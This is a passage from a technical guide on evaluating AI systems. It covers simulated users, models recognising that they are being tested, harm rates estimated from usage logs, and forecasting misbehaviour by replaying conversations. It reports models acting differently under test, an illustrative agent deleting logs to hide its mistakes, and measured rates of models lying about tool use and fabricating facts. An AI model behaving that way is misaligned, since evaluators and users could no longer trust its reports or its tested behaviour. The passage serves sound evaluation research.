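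Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether checks of this kind would catch a bad simulator. They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs. A simulator received a profile of the original user and their opening request, then worked with a new agent. The researchers made the simulator worse in ten ways, such as changing its goal, removing its requirements, making it stop early, telling it to approve broken work or telling it to favour one agent.

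A fault counted as caught if at least one measure in a set reliably scored sessions with that fault lower than normal ones. Three earlier sets of measures each caught five or six of the ten faults, and all three missed the favouritism. Their overall scores were higher for simulators told to approve broken work.

The researchers' own measures compare the ranking of agents based on simulated users' feedback with a reference ranking, compare simulated users as a group with real ones, and check whether each simulated user keeps to the original person's goal, requirements and manner. Together, the measures caught all ten faults. But the same team chose the faults and designed the measures, so this result is weak evidence that the measures would catch faults the team didn't think of.

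Detecting a fault from group averages is also much easier than identifying the individual bad sessions. With a threshold that let through 5% of the spoiled sessions, the best measure of individual sessions kept only 10% of the normal simulated sessions, but 68% of the sessions with real people. It was therefore much better at distinguishing a person from a spoiled simulator than a good simulator from a spoiled one. Group comparisons can mislead too. Making the simulator stop early raised some of its realism scores, because the normal version talked for longer than real users do.

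Normal simulators made serious mistakes too. In one case, the user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel, and the image tool failed for both agents being tested. One agent drew the images with code, and the other only supplied prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A grader relying on that reaction would have missed that one agent delivered no images.

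The researchers compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best at all three levels. Their own design, running on Claude Sonnet 5, was closest to real users as a group. SimulatorArena, an earlier design, ranked agents more accurately. On a scale where 1 means the same order, its agreement with the reference ranking was 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the Sonnet 5 version. The reference ranking came from real users' reactions, but one language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so errors in its labels could affect the reference ranking as well as the simulators' rankings.

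Which level matters depends on the claim. Ranking may be enough to decide which of two agents is more likely to give improper refunds. Estimating how often an agent gives them requires simulated customers who, as a group, push as often and as hard as real ones. For a harm that depends on one person's circumstances, as James's does, the simulator has to keep those circumstances consistent throughout the conversation.

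The evidence for several remedies is uneven. Running the test with several simulators shows whether the result depends on one of them, but they may all be too polite. Rewriting the simulator's instructions has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-matched groups. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features became more like those of people, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

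They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. This is the most direct check, although nobody in these studies has worked out how small the set can be. The dialect results suggest choosing participants who resemble the people the harm claim is about, since a simulator could seem accurate on average for a general crowd but be wrong about that group.

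### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Even a test with perfectly realistic simulated users could mislead if the model behaves differently in it than in real work. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. Researchers measure the ability by showing the model a transcript in a fresh session and asking whether it comes from a test or real use. They measure the tendency by searching the model's written reasoning for statements that it is in a test, which are called verbalised awareness. A broader measure, metagaming, counts reasoning about how the model's overseers will check or score its work.

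Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They compared ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations and traditional tests. Some of the tests checked alignment by looking for scheming or cheating, for example with a coding task that has no honest solution. Others checked capability in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 classified the transcripts and read the reasoning.

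| Measure | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% across all tests; 61.87–76.03% in alignment tests | 0.12% |
| Verbalised awareness | 1.20–26.80% in alignment tests; none detected in capability tests | 0.018% |

On each measure, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for production. At most about 14% of replays could therefore have been classified as tests, far below the share for any group of traditional tests.

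The 98.9–100% figure measures what the model can tell when someone asks it and gives it the whole record. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. These signs do no harm in a mathematics test, which measures the same skill whether or not the model knows it is an exam. Part of the gap may also come from the kind of work, since several of the tests involved programming, while the production sample was ChatGPT conversations without traffic from OpenAI's coding agent. Most of the production conversations that the model mistook for tests seemed to be users quizzing it or asking for help with schoolwork.

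Verbalised awareness is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, because the model brings up the test unprompted. But a model can notice a test without mentioning it. In the alignment tests, the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 noticed was probably between the verbalised rate and nearly 100%, which is a very wide range.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it behaves differently because of it. Suppose an agent deletes logs to hide its mistakes in 1% of the runs it believes are tests and 10% of all other runs. If it recognises 99% of test runs, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 1.1%. In real use, if it wrongly suspects a test 5% of the time, the rate will be about 9.6%.

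Williams and colleagues report that awareness of being tested seemed to affect GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replays. That judgement comes from reading the model's reasoning. To show that awareness changed the model's behaviour, evaluators would need to run the same task with and without the signs of a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 openly available models 200 harmful requests, both plain and with different statements about the situation added. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. This fell to 13.2% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they added that the situation was real.

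These averages don't support the researchers' description of safety scores from tests as an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model will behave in deployment. If models behaved better because they thought they were being graded, mentioning a grader should have lowered compliance more than saying the situation was real. Instead, it lowered compliance slightly less. Both statements may simply have made the models more careful.

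Averages can hide large changes in particular models. The researchers tested four altered versions of the requests on each of the 35 models, and 21 of the 140 comparisons with the plain version showed a statistically significant change. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 percentage points. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a small DeepSeek model flatly refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of those presented as hypothetical. Its compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the requests it no longer refused received ambiguous answers instead.

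A further experiment changed the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. The researchers found a pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts, then used it to steer the model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded moved by 7.5 percentage points, rising when they pushed the model towards "evaluation" and falling when they pushed it towards "deployment". Random changes of the same size had no such effect. This is good evidence that the internal signal can affect behaviour, but the effect in this model was the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave more safely when they detect a test.

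Models that were better at picking out test transcripts were less affected by the wording around a harmful request (a correlation of −0.79), and this held after adjusting for model size.

These results may not carry over to the most capable models. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and in the behavioural tests models were told what situation they were in rather than having to infer it. A more capable model that notices an implausible detail in a mock office might react differently. GPT-5.2's high rate of metagaming is a reason to run the same comparison on models like it, but it doesn't show in which direction their behaviour would change.

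### Reducing the effect of recognition

The simplest remedy is to remove the obvious signs of a test. Nayan and colleagues measured how well models tell test transcripts from deployment transcripts, using a score in which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The best model scored 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts. On prompts designed so that models could not identify tests by an exam-like format, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well before did no better than guessing. Much of these models' apparent awareness is therefore sensitivity to format, which an evaluator can change.

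A model with a lower recognition score may still be able to distinguish tests from deployment. In another experiment, the researchers reworded questions until some models answered them much less accurately. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could still separate test from deployment questions almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.98. An evaluator who only asks the model whether it is in a test could conclude too early that it can't tell.

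Evaluators can measure the change in behaviour directly by running each scenario in a test-like and a deployment-like version. Nayan and colleagues recommend reporting the size and direction of the difference for each kind of cue, and including harmless prompts to see how much results vary by chance. In their harmless comparisons, the average difference was only 0.14 percentage points. The results also depend on the grader. Across the same 140 comparisons, a keyword search found one significant change and a language model found 21. Comparing the two versions can't remove the effect of the model recognising a test, and it covers only the cues that the evaluator thought to vary.

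Using real conversations brings recognition close to its production level, as the GPT-5.2 comparison shows, but the evaluator loses control over which situations arise. An evaluator can try to keep some realism and some control by starting from a real session and adding the dangerous element, such as a missing backup. The addition might reveal the test, so the evaluator would need to measure recognition again.

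Researchers can also try to make a model act as if it were deployed by changing its internal activity. Nayan and colleagues have so far tested this on a few open models. Small changes at a single layer had little effect, and the stronger changes that shifted behaviour in Llama also altered its performance on other tasks. An evaluator using this method would be measuring a modified model, and would still need evidence that the original behaves the same way in deployment.

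## Estimating how often a harm occurs from records of real use

A constructed test can show that an agent deletes a database in 3% of runs, but not how often real users put an agent in the situation tested. Developers store production traffic that could be used to estimate this, but few have published counts. Bengio and colleagues report that people do use AI for scams, blackmail and fabricated intimate images, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are.

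### From a log to a rate

The evaluator first defines the population, meaning the product, users and dates that the rate will describe, and decides what counts as one unit. The choice of unit can change the rate a great deal. If 1,000 people each send 100 messages in a week and only one of those messages is about suicide, the rate is 0.1% of users but 0.001% of messages. A rate per user also depends on the period, because someone who raises the subject once a year will be counted in one week out of 52 but in every year.

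The evaluator then draws a random sample. Sampling messages gives heavy users more weight than sampling users does. Conversations from one person also tend to resemble each other, so a million conversations from 10,000 people are less informative than a million conversations each from a different person. If some languages or topics matter more, the evaluator can sample them more heavily and then reweight the results to match their true shares.

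Before people read the sample, software should remove names, email addresses and other identifying details. This can also remove facts the grader needs, such as the user's age or a rare illness. Developers can avoid this by having a model grade the full conversation on their own servers and pass on only the label.

Records of real use can be graded like any other transcript, but the grader must be able to answer that nothing is wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a model that has to criticise every conversation will find a fault in each, however small. The resulting categories overstate how often things go wrong.

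The last steps are to correct the observed rate for the grader's mistakes and to report an interval around the corrected rate. Both are difficult when the harm is rare.

### How Clio summarises conversations that nobody reads

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. A model first answers a set of questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Software then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups neighbouring answers into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short summary. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a broad category such as writing and work down to a narrow one such as dark comedy.

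Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of its answers, and Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. The model that writes the cluster summaries also has instructions to omit private information, and a final model deletes any cluster whose summary still contains some. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the remaining clusters. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attack can defeat these protections on a local copy of Clio containing synthetic medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system too difficult to be worth the effort.

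Clio costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. On 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, it identified the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. That is accurate enough to compare broad uses such as coding and writing, but a grader that misclassified 6% of conversations couldn't count a harm that occurs in one of every 10,000.

The method is best at finding patterns across many conversations. It once revealed a network of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. It is poor at finding isolated events, because one extreme case doesn't form a cluster. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

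Anthropic has since used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, for much more than safety. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Economic Index began with about a million conversations from one week, which the company filtered to those about work. Anthropic (2026) now lets anyone query the Index's data through Claude. In another privacy-preserving study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people.

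### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of conversations. The chance that a random sample of n conversations contains no case is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to show that a sample of this size has a 95% chance of including at least one case if the true rate is 0.003%.

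The same formula gives the roughly 10% chance mentioned earlier of finding a once-in-10-million failure in a sample of one million conversations. If the failure doesn't appear, the upper bound on its rate is three per million, which is 30 times the true rate. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the evaluator couldn't rule out 300 failures a day when about 10 actually occur.

The bound assumes that the grader would have recognised any case of the harm. If the grader catches only half of the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also assumes that the conversations are independent, which is false when a few people account for most of a harm. The evaluator should then count people instead of conversations. If a million conversations came from 50,000 users and none of the conversations showed the harm, the bound is three in 50,000 users.

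A rate estimated from a few cases is still uncertain. Ten cases in a million conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 per million.

### When most of the flags are false

A grader's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it doesn't flag. Suppose that one million conversations include 100 true cases, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. It will flag 90 of the true cases and 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 5,090 flagged conversations are true cases, so the rate estimated from the flags is about 50 times the true rate.

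*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) compares detecting rare sensitive conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations.

If the evaluator knows both error rates, a standard formula recovers the true rate:

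true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.00509 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.0001, which is correct. But the result depends on subtracting two nearly equal numbers. If the evaluator believed the specificity was 99.6%, the formula would give about 1,200 cases per million instead of 100. At 99.4%, it would give about minus 1,000.

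Evaluators can't measure specificity precisely enough by hand to avoid this. Labelling 1,000 harmless conversations leaves specificity uncertain by roughly 0.4 percentage points either way. The evaluator would need nearly 10 million labelled conversations to estimate the 100 cases to within 50. Even if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, chance variation in the number of false flags would leave the estimate uncertain by more than 150 cases either way.

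It is usually better to have people read the flagged conversations. If they read all 5,090 and judge them correctly, they will find the 90 real cases. They can then read a random 10,000 of the conversations that the grader passed. This sample will probably contain no cases, so by the 3/n rule up to about 300 might remain among the conversations nobody read. The evaluator can then report a total between 90 and about 390. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on an assumed specificity.

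Clusters can help an evaluator find the sources of errors. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's ratings and looked for clusters where the two disagreed. The classifiers had flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because the second model could be wrong too, these comparisons can help locate errors but don't establish either error rate.

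### What three large studies counted

Three studies by AI developers illustrate these methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations in which Claude could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion or writing every message they send in a romantic relationship. OpenAI counted ChatGPT users who showed signs of severe distress or emotional reliance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers what agents do and how closely people supervise them.

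| | Sharma and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, 12–19 December 2025 | ChatGPT traffic; no sample size given | 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents; 500,000 Claude Code sessions |
| Method | One Claude model screens out irrelevant conversations; a stronger one rates the rest from none to severe | A detection system applies definitions reviewed by clinicians | Claude rates each tool call for risk, autonomy and human involvement |
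| Main figures | Severe potential to distort beliefs: 0.076%. Signs of actual distortion: 0.048% for beliefs, 0.018% for actions | Possible psychosis or mania: 0.07% of weekly users. Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent: 0.15%. Heightened emotional attachment: 0.15% | At least one apparent safeguard: 80% of calls. Apparent human involvement: 73%. Apparently irreversible: 0.8% |
| What they couldn't observe | A person's values, later conversations and most actions outside the chat | Rare cases that are hard to detect; estimates may change materially | Whole sessions of customers' agents; whether actions were real or part of a test |

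The severe cases of belief distortion come to about 1,140 conversations. Sharma and colleagues checked the grader against human ratings, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a moderate conversation rated as severe counts as agreement. Their analysis of how beliefs become distorted covers 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, which suggests that moderate ones are about five times as common as severe ones. If the grader wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up roughly half of the severe count.

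Grading in stages reduces false flags. The researchers checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude wrote, only in conversations already rated moderate or severe. Roughly 13,000 conversations had such a rating for actions, and about 270 of them showed signs of actual harm. A false-positive rate of 1% would account for about 130 of the 270, or nearly half. The same rate across all 1.5 million conversations would have produced 15,000 false cases. But the first screen also misses some true cases. It kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

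Sharma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.016% to 0.021% for harm to actions, but this covers only sampling error. They think the true figure is probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, although false flags would inflate the estimate.

Their results also show that the average depends heavily on what people use the model for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of traffic.

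OpenAI's figures mostly measure who is using ChatGPT, which is the context share in the harm formula. They don't show how often a reply made someone worse off. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly users, so the 0.15% who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent amount to about 1.2 million people each week. The percentages of messages are lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts. The two suicide figures aren't directly comparable, because the message figure also includes implicit signs.

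OpenAI reports that after an update to GPT-5, replies that fell short of its guidelines in difficult mental health conversations became 65% less common in production. It doesn't publish the rate before or after, so an outsider can't work out how many people received such replies. It also reports that 92% of the new model's replies complied with the guidelines in a set of test conversations, compared with 27% for the earlier version, but it chose those conversations because they were hard. The clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

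The agent study's results are hard to interpret mainly because it counts tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending an email. An agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that makes a single bank transfer, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. The share of calls that are irreversible is therefore a poor guide to the share of agents or tasks that involve an irreversible step. It is also low enough for small grading errors to matter. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% of calls labelled irreversible would be errors.

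Anthropic calls its estimate of human involvement an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But the company also says that customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it, which would make the estimate too low. Many of the riskiest actions seemed to be security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades went through.

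Records of complete Claude Code sessions show how users supervise the agent, which a constructed test would have to assume. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An evaluator who wants to know whether someone would stop an agent before it deletes a database could use figures like these to set up a more realistic test.

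### Who is missing from the logs

Each of these rates describes only the traffic the researchers could analyse. Clio's published research on chat excludes business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who uses Claude through another company's product. It would therefore miss an assistant that a clinic built on Claude, where a wrong dose could cause serious harm.

The evaluator can at least calculate how much the missing conversations might change the estimate. Suppose the logs cover 60% of conversations, and a harm occurs in one in 10,000 of those. If the rate is ten times higher in the other 40%, the overall rate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10, or 4.6 in 10,000, and a larger sample of the logs would not reveal this.

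Harm can also develop over several conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't see a user become dependent on Claude over months. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with detecting self-harm and threats to others, because the signs can be subtle and spread across messages. Another company may also hold some of the relevant records, if someone asks one chatbot about a drug and a different one about the dose.

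Older records may no longer exist. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends using more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, because people who leave ratings may differ from other users, and the kind of person who leaves them may have changed.

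Most outcomes never appear in the log. Complaints are a poor substitute, because people don't always notice that something has gone wrong. The rated conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

### What people outside the company can use

Sheahan and Carroll, who work on this at OpenAI, acknowledge that outside evaluators generally can't get production data. A developer can give outsiders the kind of access to the data that employees have, or run their studies for them. Anthropic tried the second approach in 2026 with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. The researchers were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked.

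This let them choose their own questions but left them little ability to check the answers. The results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and nobody could read the conversations to see whether Claude had interpreted it as intended. The groups practised on the public WildChat conversations, which Sheahan and Carroll also use as a substitute for private data. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it suspected that the wording had caused Claude to answer incorrectly.

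Anyone can read public conversations and dispute their labels, but the users and their requests may be unusual. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests for image-generation prompts. Another public collection contained more attempts to test a model's limits than Claude's traffic did. People who know their chats will be published may also avoid the subjects an evaluator of self-harm or delusion most needs to study.

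Donated histories contain more about each person, and researchers can ask the donors what happened afterwards. These histories suit fairly common harms, such as health advice that ignores a user's condition, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied with histories from 1,252 people. For rare harms, there are too few donors. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 1,252 would include about one such person, and people with these signs might also be less willing than others to donate.

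## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Records of real use cover only models that have already been released. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how often it will misbehave, and can estimate this by replaying real conversations with it. OpenAI researchers call this method deployment simulation and have published what seems to be the only large test of it.

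### The five steps

Williams and colleagues choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after the chosen message in each conversation. The new model then writes the next reply in software that imitates the live product.

In the third step, an automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list. The researchers add any they care about, then freeze a grader prompt for every category. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that the grader flags.

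Finally, after release, the same graders label the new model's real traffic. The researchers check whether their list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rate was to the actual one. They calculate the error by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller. If the replay predicts 20 false claims of having searched the web per 100,000 replies and the actual rate is 40, the error is 2, the same as if the replay had predicted 80.

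Few safety tests produce a forecast that can be checked against results after release. But the same grader labels the replies before and after release. If it flags harmless jokes as harassment, it will do so both times, and the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are too high. This matters for behaviours that occur a few times in 100,000 replies, because false flags can easily outnumber true cases.

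### How the researchers tested it

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories, including 11 of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and any use of the models through other companies' products.

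The researchers compared replay with two other forecasting methods. The first uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses these in its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), but warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. To turn these error rates into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category, relating three earlier models' scores to those models' real rates. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this is a weak baseline for predicting exact rates. The second method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as its predecessor did.

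The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts, which are the main ones, on 20 April, when people had been using the model for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

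The best-known result covers disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate rose or fell in 92% of cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 54%. When the researchers included the misaligned behaviours, for which there are no challenging prompts, replay was right in 84% of cases.

Both percentages are imprecise because they come from only 13 cases, of which replay predicted 12 correctly (92%) and the challenging prompts seven (54%). Only four of the 13 concern GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the other nine predictions retrospectively. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were about extremism, where every model had scored zero on the prompts, so the scores gave no basis for predicting a direction. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven.

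It is fair to count ties like these against challenging prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show that the new model is worse. The rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and replay predicted a rise. But the evidence that replay predicts direction better is weaker than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

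### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was 1.5.

Both figures are less impressive when compared with the simplest alternative, which is to use the previous model's rates as the forecast. In the figures published for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the replay forecasts correlate with the observed rates at about 0.88, and GPT-5.2's rates do so at about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both. The correlations are high because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome.

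Replay is most useful where the old rate is a bad guide, and its results there were mixed. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
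| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay's best forecast was for lying about tools, whose rate more than tripled, almost exactly as predicted. Its worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast implied that this behaviour had almost disappeared, but the rate tripled and ended up 21 times higher than predicted. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

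To compare the forecasts overall, the researchers scored each one with

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among the N sampled. The loss is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. They averaged the difference in loss over the categories and asked how often chance alone would produce an average at least as favourable to replay. These are the resulting p-values:

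| Version of the analysis | Replay against GPT-5.2's rates | Replay against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts after corrections to the comparison | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same. It had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. That average depends heavily on a few behaviours. Replay's much lower loss on lying about tools and much higher loss on fabricated facts almost cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the remaining gap. The result is therefore consistent with replay usually predicting a little better than the old rate and occasionally much worse.

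The comparison with challenging prompts is more favourable to replay but shouldn't count as a confirmed prediction. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the challenging-prompts forecasts. Correcting it improved those forecasts, and the researchers say the final p-value of 0.047 is not confirmatory. They also reported that they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made replay look better.

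Replay was closer than the old rate to the rate after release in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours replay, because the old rate is certain to be wrong in categories chosen for having changed. Replay was closer in only three of the nine categories that changed less. Before release, the evaluator doesn't know which categories will change. Replay can suggest which ones will, but it also predicted some large changes that didn't happen, such as a halving of fabricated facts.

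### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay software doesn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and had it replay openings from its own conversations. The forecast then splits into two parts:

forecast / observed rate = (replay of GPT-5.2 openings / replay of GPT-5.4 openings) × (replay of GPT-5.4 openings / observed rate)

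GPT-5.4 writes all the replies. Only the conversations differ in the first ratio, so it measures the effect of different traffic. The second ratio compares a replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations with the rate observed in them, so a difference should come from the replay environment. The two effects can also offset each other. If the old openings double a rate and the replay environment halves it, the forecast will match the observed rate.

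The software caused more of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment alone must have lowered the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies through different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause. Calculator hacking requires a browser, so a browser that works differently in the replay could suppress it, but the paper doesn't establish that this happened.

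Changes in traffic probably mattered less because the two samples came from the same product and were only a few months apart, so people were still asking ChatGPT for roughly the same things. The researchers caution that this finding may not apply to a release that lets people do something new.

Even without a new model, misbehaviour rates often change more from week to week than they do between releases. Changes OpenAI made to the product may explain some of this variation, but it is still a reason to replay the most recent conversations available rather than sample from several months as the researchers did.

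An evaluator can check the environment before release by having the current model replay its own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with its known ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own traffic, the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the disallowed content errors, but it could not explain several of the misaligned behaviour errors.

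OpenAI also compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rate. If the software halves both models' rates, the ratio between them will still be right. OpenAI used this method to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. It tested every category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the changes it reports could easily be noise.

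Comparing two models' replays can predict the wrong direction of change. For disallowed sexual content, GPT-5.2's replay gave a rate of 100.3 per 100,000 and GPT-5.4's gave 92.1, which predicted a fall. The real rate rose from 88.7 to 110.2. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's real rate would have correctly predicted a rise, though a smaller one.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was looking for

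The audit in step three is meant to find failures that aren't yet on the list. Calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and they report that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. The result is retrospective and covers one fairly common behaviour, and they describe it as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

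For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculate that they would probably have found any that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. This assumes that the audit catches every kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, but they haven't measured whether it does. If the audit missed an unfamiliar kind of deception every time, they would still have found nothing new.

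### Replaying agents without touching live systems

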